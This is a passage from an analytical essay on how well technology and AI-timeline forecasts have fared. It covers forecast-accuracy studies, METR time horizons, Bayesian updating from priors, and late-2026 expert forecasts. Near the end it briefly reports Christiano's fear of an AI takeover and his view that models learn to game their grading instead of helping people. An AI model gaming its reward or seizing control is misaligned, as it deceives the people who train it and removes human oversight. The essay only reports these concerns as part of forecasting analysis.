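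Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, whose 2013 study Kott and Perconti cite, found much lower success rates, about 38% for technology forecasts covering the next ten years and 14% for those that looked further ahead. Much of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if it missed the actual year by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, so a twenty-year forecast could be off by at most six years in either direction. Kott and Perconti accepted any technology that existed anywhere by 2020, however early it had appeared, gave partial credit, and dropped forecasts that were too vague to assess.

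Choices like these can make a record look good or bad without any change in the forecasters' skill. Kott and Perconti also cite a 1981 study of 18 scenarios for mental health care, of which 13 (72%) turned out as predicted over thirty years. But half of the predictions were that something would *not* happen, which is often easy to get right.

Fye and colleagues examined nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts more accurate than long-term ones. This fits Albright's suggestion that steady trends made computing easier to predict.

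Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, doubts that such studies can teach us much. He searched for reliable evidence on forecasts of ten years or more as part of his work for Open Philanthropy, and paid for a follow-up to the study by Fye and colleagues, which Carie Mullins completed in 2018. He found the follow-up's results hard to learn from too. Many old forecasts are too vague to score, such as a prediction from 1964 that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a computer that could beat anyone at chess would count, or whether anything in 2000 would.

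The forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they were 50% sure of each, but overconfident if they were 90% sure. Without stated probabilities, nobody can calculate a Brier score to compare these experts with Gott's rule or Davidson's method. The studies have no convincing baseline either, such as what a simple extrapolation or a poll of educated people would have predicted at the time, so nobody can tell how hard the predictions were.

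The studies have a more serious gap when used to judge experts who say that AI is far off, because they mostly start from predictions that something would arrive and check whether it did. Such studies would miss Rutherford's mistake, which was to dismiss something that did arrive. They would also miss technologies that forecasters never predicted. A military planner in 1930 whose predictions had all come true by 1945 could still have failed to foresee the atomic bomb. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count such failures, which they consider just as serious as false alarms.

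## How forecasts of AI itself have done, and how fast evidence should replace the prior

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s. For about sixty years, every predicted date that passed turned out to be too early. Since 2020, however, AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected.

### Ninety-five dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined the older predictions. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) had collected 257 predictions about AI from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities, 62 from experts and 33 from journalists, writers and other amateurs. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if someone gave a range and the year itself if someone gave a year with even odds.

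Experts' predicted dates for AGI often differed by fifty years, and three experts predicted dates after 2100. The most common prediction was 16 to 25 years from the time of writing, given by 21 of the 62 experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 amateurs (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and these had a similar spread of waiting times to the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise did not visibly improve the predictions. They had expected this because people learn to judge well through quick feedback, which AGI forecasters don't get.

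They also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. The theory failed because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks. Only predictions of AI before 2012 could have failed by then, which leaves out the longer-range ones. The fifteen failures also share one cause, that AI had not arrived, so they are closer to one failure than to fifteen. Repeatedly predicting AI in "twenty years" can be reasonable too. If the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year, the median forecast stays the same distance away for as long as AGI has not arrived. A median of twenty years implies about a 3.4% chance each year, and a 14% chance of getting from 1956 to 2012 without AGI.

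Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote on his blog in 2011 that he expected human-level AGI around 2028. That was 17 years away, near the lower end of the range that Armstrong and Sotala found suspicious. His forecast may still turn out to be about right. Their study shows that most forecasts in that range carried little information, but it doesn't show that everyone who made one was guessing.

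They also distinguished "grind", which people can schedule, from "insight", which they can't. Their example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, and they thought the problem's age hinted that it was probably not about to be solved. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge proved it with the help of AI. If developers can get insights by using more computing power, the distinction is less useful to a forecaster than it was in 2012.

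### From the 2050s to a few years

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to improve on expert intuition about when transformative AI would arrive. Her report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computing power it would take to train such a system by comparing the task with the human brain, a human childhood and the whole of evolution. It then estimated when somebody could afford that much. Her median forecast was the early 2050s, which she moved to about 2040 two years later.

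Scott Alexander reviewed the report on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026 and concluded that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project". The parameter was how fast better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result. Cotra's estimate came from the only study available, the ImageNet measurement that Davidson also used, and was far too low for language models.

A commenter offered another explanation, that social pressure had largely fixed the answer in advance. If Cotra had used a higher figure for that parameter, she might have adjusted another one until the date sounded reasonable. The commenter pointed out that her 2022 revision listed about five changes, none of which simply raised the parameter at fault, and that her forecast moved in the same direction as opinion around her. Alexander replied that she had little choice of figure, and that the date would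 have been much too late even if she had rounded it up instead of down. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside. The social pressure explanation would also apply to the many forecasters who had no model.

Forecasters on the site Metaculus moved further than Cotra did. In 2020, their median date for the first "general AI system" was 2062, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). By early 2025, the median wait had fallen to about five years. Under a constant hazard, cutting the median wait from 42 years to five raises the chance of arrival within ten years from 15% to 75%, which requires a Bayes factor of about 17. Either the forecasters saw very strong evidence in those years or the first figure was a poor summary of what they already knew.

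Researchers changed their forecasts less. The survey that Yudkowsky cited in 2017 was the first of a series by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts. In 2022 the respondents put even odds on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the 2023 survey, after ChatGPT's release, the date was 2047, 13 years earlier. But when the 2023 survey asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116, so the change in wording made a 69-year difference, far more than the shift between surveys.

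### Todd's scorecard

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared eighteen months of AI forecasts with what had happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

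METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, or 80% of the time in a stricter version.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics questions | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, difficult programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
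| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more bullish than most people on the first two. He gives two reasons for his misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a result halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also forgot that benchmark scores do not rise in a straight line. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has improved about as much as one that goes from 10% to 20%.

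Splitting the difference between the two trends was not obviously irrational, because someone who gives them even odds should expect something in between. Continuing to do so as the results came in would have been a mistake, but Todd says he had stopped by the end of 2025.

Mathematics surprised people the most. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked over a thousand researchers when AI would solve an open problem as difficult as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. If we assume a constant hazard, the researchers' median implies about a 4% chance of a solution by then. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

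Forecasters have done quite well a year ahead, at least on some measures. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey that asked people to predict benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts were fairly close on two other tests and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Todd also notes that most forecasters, including himself, correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment, the kind of effect that would make it transformative.

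Most of this scoring is voluntary. Todd scored his own forecasts, and Daniel Kokotajlo scores an essay he wrote in 2021 in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Forecasters who did badly in unremarkable ways have less reason to score themselves. Cotra, who now works at METR, revisited her forecasts early because she could already see that she had been wrong. She writes in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the software forecasts she made on 14 January 2026 felt much too conservative within weeks.

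### The curve that did not flatten

METR had found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019, which is exponential growth. On 9 February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani published a forecast in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that instead fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply at first and then levels off, to the fifteen leading models in METR's data. They estimated that the curve had passed its turning point, after which growth slows, on 6 June 2025.

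The result depends on how Ge and colleagues measured errors. METR fitted the logarithm of the time horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for an early model and a late one. Ge and colleagues fitted the time horizon itself. On that scale GPT-2, which could manage tasks of a few seconds, hardly counts, and the newest models determine almost all of the fit. A short stretch of an exponential curve is hard to tell from the middle of an S-curve because both look nearly straight. Ge and colleagues' curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's, but they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the two curves were fitted to different targets.

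An S-curve of this type is halfway to its ceiling at the turning point. METR's figures for models released around June 2025 were between one and a half and two hours, so the curve implied a ceiling of three to four hours. In a reply to comments on his February review, Alexander put the best models at about six hours already. By April they could do three-hour tasks 80% of the time. In his May essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander ranks the forecast first in a "Hall Of Fame" of mistaken predictions that a trend would level off, ahead of official projections for solar power and for birth rates in countries where they are falling.

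The paper's second model has held up somewhat better. It treats a system's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for training it to reason step by step. The first curve reached its inflection point in November 2024, and the second was due to reach its own in June 2026. The model's forecast matched METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. In October, Todd thought an 80% horizon of six hours by the end of the year was on track. That would be double the April figure, so the flattening this model predicted does not seem to have happened either.

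Ge and colleagues wrote that they meant only to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to establish a rigorous one of their own. They also wrote that continued exponential growth was plausible. The conference version has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Their forecast was bad, but their best argument still holds. If steady growth is really a series of S-curves, each from a new method, then it lasts only while new methods keep coming, and no one can tell from the past curve whether they will.

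Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds an acceleration on three of four measures and traces it to reasoning models. This matches Ge and colleagues' account of the cause of recent progress, but not of its direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data with different statistical models and questions how useful time horizons are. But horizons rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 in early 2023 to six hours three years later. That is six or seven doublings, and no reasonable choice of statistical model would make it show no progress.

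### What the record can test

The arrival or absence of AGI can't refute Davidson's 8% chance of AGI by 2036, because a single forecast of a single event can't be well or badly calibrated. Ten of the sixteen years his forecast covers remain. If AGI does arrive by then, an event with an 8% probability will have happened, which is unusual but doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

One of Davidson's versions counts growth in the computing power behind the largest AI system. With the cheaper of his two projects, that computing power would grow by a little over three orders of magnitude in the 16 years from 2020 to 2036. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, the computing power used to train leading models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, it would grow by three orders of magnitude in about five years.

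This was a big error, but correcting it changes the forecast surprisingly little. With the more expensive project, growth of over six orders of magnitude still gave only a 13% chance by 2036, compared with 7% for the cheaper one. The method has no input for what the systems built with that computing power can do. Fast progress shows that the prior left out a great deal of evidence that had become available by 2026, but it doesn't show that 8% was the wrong prior.

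Forecasters learn more from predictions that come due sooner. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten such predictions, two for each of five kinds of work, such as mathematics and video. Each pair had matched a task that AI was given about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year with a harder one given about a 20% chance. If AI fails at most of the easier tasks, the forecaster was too optimistic, and if it manages most of the harder ones, the forecaster was too pessimistic. The ten predictions are not independent, because one good new model could settle several at once. The items on Todd's list are not independent either, because much of the list records a single surprise, that the faster trend continued.

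### From 12.5% to 59%

Suppose a forecaster starts with Gott's rule and counts from 1956, which gives a 12.5% chance that transformative AI arrives within the next ten years. Updating is easiest in odds. Under this rule, if a wait has lasted t years, the odds that it ends within the next s years are s to t, so here they are 10 to 70, or 1 to 7.

Now the forecaster takes account of evidence with a Bayes factor of 10. The odds become 10 to 7, and the probability is

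10 / (10 + 7) ≈ 59%

One moderately strong piece of evidence is enough to turn "probably not" into "probably". But other priors lead to other answers:

| Prior chance within ten years | Bayes factor 3 | Bayes factor 10 | Bayes factor 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (every year equally likely, up to 1,000) | 3% | 9% | 23% |
| 5% (log-uniform, counted from 1956) | 14% | 34% | 61% |
| 12.5% (Gott's rule, counted from 1956) | 30% | 59% | 81% |
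| 33% (log-uniform, counted from today) | 60% | 83% | 94% |

The prior still matters after evidence that multiplies the odds by 10. Two forecasters who began at 5% and 33% would then be at 34% and 83%, and they would still make different plans. The odds at 33% are about ten times those at 5%, and the evidence has to be much stronger than that difference before the two agree. It would have to multiply the odds by a factor in the hundreds.

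A factor of 10 is also a demanding standard, because the evidence should be compared with worlds where transformative AI comes in 2045, and in many of those AI would look impressive in 2026 too. People often compare the evidence only with a world in which AI research has stalled.

Evidence usually bears on how AI works rather than directly on the arrival date, which further weakens its effect on the forecast. For example, a fast model of progress might give transformative AI a 60% chance of arriving within ten years, and a slow model 5%. A forecaster who puts about 14% on the fast model gets 12.5% overall. Evidence that is ten times as probable under the fast model raises that model's weight to 61% and the chance of arrival to 39%. If the evidence bore directly on the date, the chance of arrival would rise to 59%. The odds of arrival are multiplied by about 4.4 instead of 10, because AI could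 take longer than ten years even if the fast model is right.

### The fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of thirteen of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss is a model's error in predicting unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code, before any further training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

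We would expect to see this if AI had begun to speed up its own development, but there are more ordinary explanations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that the company's president described the model released around the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On that account, the sudden improvement was delayed progress. The fitted lines imply a fall of about 0.07 from late 2022 to February 2026 and about 0.12 in the nine months after that. Spread evenly over the whole period, the total fall is a little under 0.05 a year, or roughly twice the old rate.

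Something similar may have happened at Anthropic. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, by a factor of about two. OpenAI sped up in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic in late 2025. People attributed Anthropic's speed-up to AI coding assistants, but nobody had needed them to explain OpenAI's.

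It is also unclear how much a lower loss improves capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which also publishes Anthropic's own curve, the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, makes the general point that the loss does not depend on this second stage.

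The reverse has happened too, with a break in OpenAI's loss that does not appear in two broad indices of capability. To explain the gap, METR's researchers hypothesised on 5 December that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as written reasoning (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), doubts that but grants that OpenAI tested on a small amount of text. He also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

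Yudkowsky's remark is the main reason not to give the loss data a factor of 10. Nobody knows what loss transformative AI requires, so a faster fall in loss brings it closer by an unknown amount. A factor of two or three seems generous enough until the new rate has lasted longer.

### Proofs, and AI that does research

The 2026 proofs are stronger evidence. Most researchers did not expect them for decades, and they count heavily against any view that AI can only recombine what people have already worked out. If such results had a 4% chance of appearing by now under the slow model and a 40% chance under a fast one, they favor the fast model by a factor of 10. The factor should be lower for the arrival date, as the example above shows.

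How much lower depends on whether other work resembles mathematics. A computer can check a proof, so a system can try an enormous number of ideas and keep the one that works. Nobody can check a new drug or a company reorganisation that quickly. But a good deal of science and nearly all software can be tested to some extent, so it would be a mistake in the other direction to accept every proof and hardly change one's date on the grounds that most valuable work is hard to check. A factor of 3 to 5 for transformative AI within ten years looks defensible. That single factor should cover all of the autumn's proofs together, because they came from the same advance.

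AI's share of AI research could deserve more weight than either. If AI systems take over the work that produces better AI systems, the hazard rate itself goes up. Anyone who thinks the wait depends on the amount of research done, rather than the time that passes, should then expect that research to accumulate much faster. But the public evidence is poorest here. Anthropic let METR see a lot of internal information for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence was ambiguous, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about what it meant.

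Several commonly cited observations should get a Bayes factor close to 1, meaning that they should barely change the prior. Developers choose benchmarks that are just beyond current systems, so AI would keep beating them even if transformative AI were far off. Revenue shows that AI is useful, but it could be useful for decades without transforming anything. A company would like to announce that AGI has arrived whether transformative AI is near or far. The failure of the Wharton forecast adds no evidence beyond the results that contradicted it.

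### Where informed people stand in late 2026

Current forecasts differ a great deal, partly because they concern different events. Digg reported in November that Legg now sees a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI", meaning AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, before 2028. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Forbes Australia quoted Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI on human feedback, as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

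Ege Erdil, who helped devise the version of Laplace's rule that does not depend on the unit of time, is the most cautious of the group. In a debate Patel hosted on 27 November, his median date for full automation was 2040. He gave about a 20% chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert.

For comparison, the last column shows the Bayes factor that would take someone from Gott's rule, counted from 1956, to each forecast:

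| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Bayes factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | about 120 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | likely by 2030 | 17 or more |
| Ord | Transformative AI | median 2038 | about 6 |
| Erdil | Full automation | median 2040 | 5 |
| Christiano | AI takeover | "high risk" within three years | no figure given |

The column gives only a rough comparison, because the rule makes no distinction between these events. Minimal AGI is a lower bar than the rest, so someone could reasonably have started with a higher prior for it. Legg's forecast and Erdil's median could both come true if AI reaches ordinary human ability in 2027 and then takes thirteen years to spread through every job, including the physical ones. Christiano is forecasting an AI takeover, which would require very powerful AI, so the chance of such AI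 arriving in those three years must be at least as high as whatever probability he has in mind. But people might call even a 10% chance of a takeover "high".

The main disagreement is about the next two or three years, and about research. Patel was persuaded by mathematics and expects AI development to go the same way. Erdil has argued since at least 2025 that AI research also needs experiments, which take computing power, so a large supply of AI researchers would soon be waiting for computers to test their ideas on. Christiano worries about training, in which developers reward models for high scores. He thinks the models are learning to game the grading instead of helping people. That makes transformative AI more dangerous but does not bring it closer.

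None of these forecasts still relies on ignorance for the near future. Even Erdil's 20% chance before 2029 is far above the 3% that Gott's rule gives. Ignorance matters more for later dates. Ord gives a 10% chance to a wait of more than a century, more because he thinks he and everyone else might be badly wrong than because he has an account of what would take so long.

The principle of indifference also underlies a naive forecast that Alexander suggested in the comments on his February review. He gave AI progress equal chances of running slower than the trend, on the trend or faster, and concluded that AGI has a 66% chance of arriving within five to ten years. Someone who split "slower" into a little slower, much slower and stopped, and gave all five outcomes equal chances, would get 40%. One commenter objected with a specific reason to expect delay, which was that the industry's finances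 might collapse and bring on another AI winter. Alexander guessed that a collapse would delay AGI by only a year or two, because Google or another rich company would buy the data centres and carry on.

OpenAI's loss curve should help distinguish Patel's view from Erdil's during 2027. If the break came from a backlog of research that finally produced results, the loss should return to falling by 0.02 to 0.05 a year. If AI is now driving the improvement and computing power is not limiting it, the loss should fall by another 0.16 or more.
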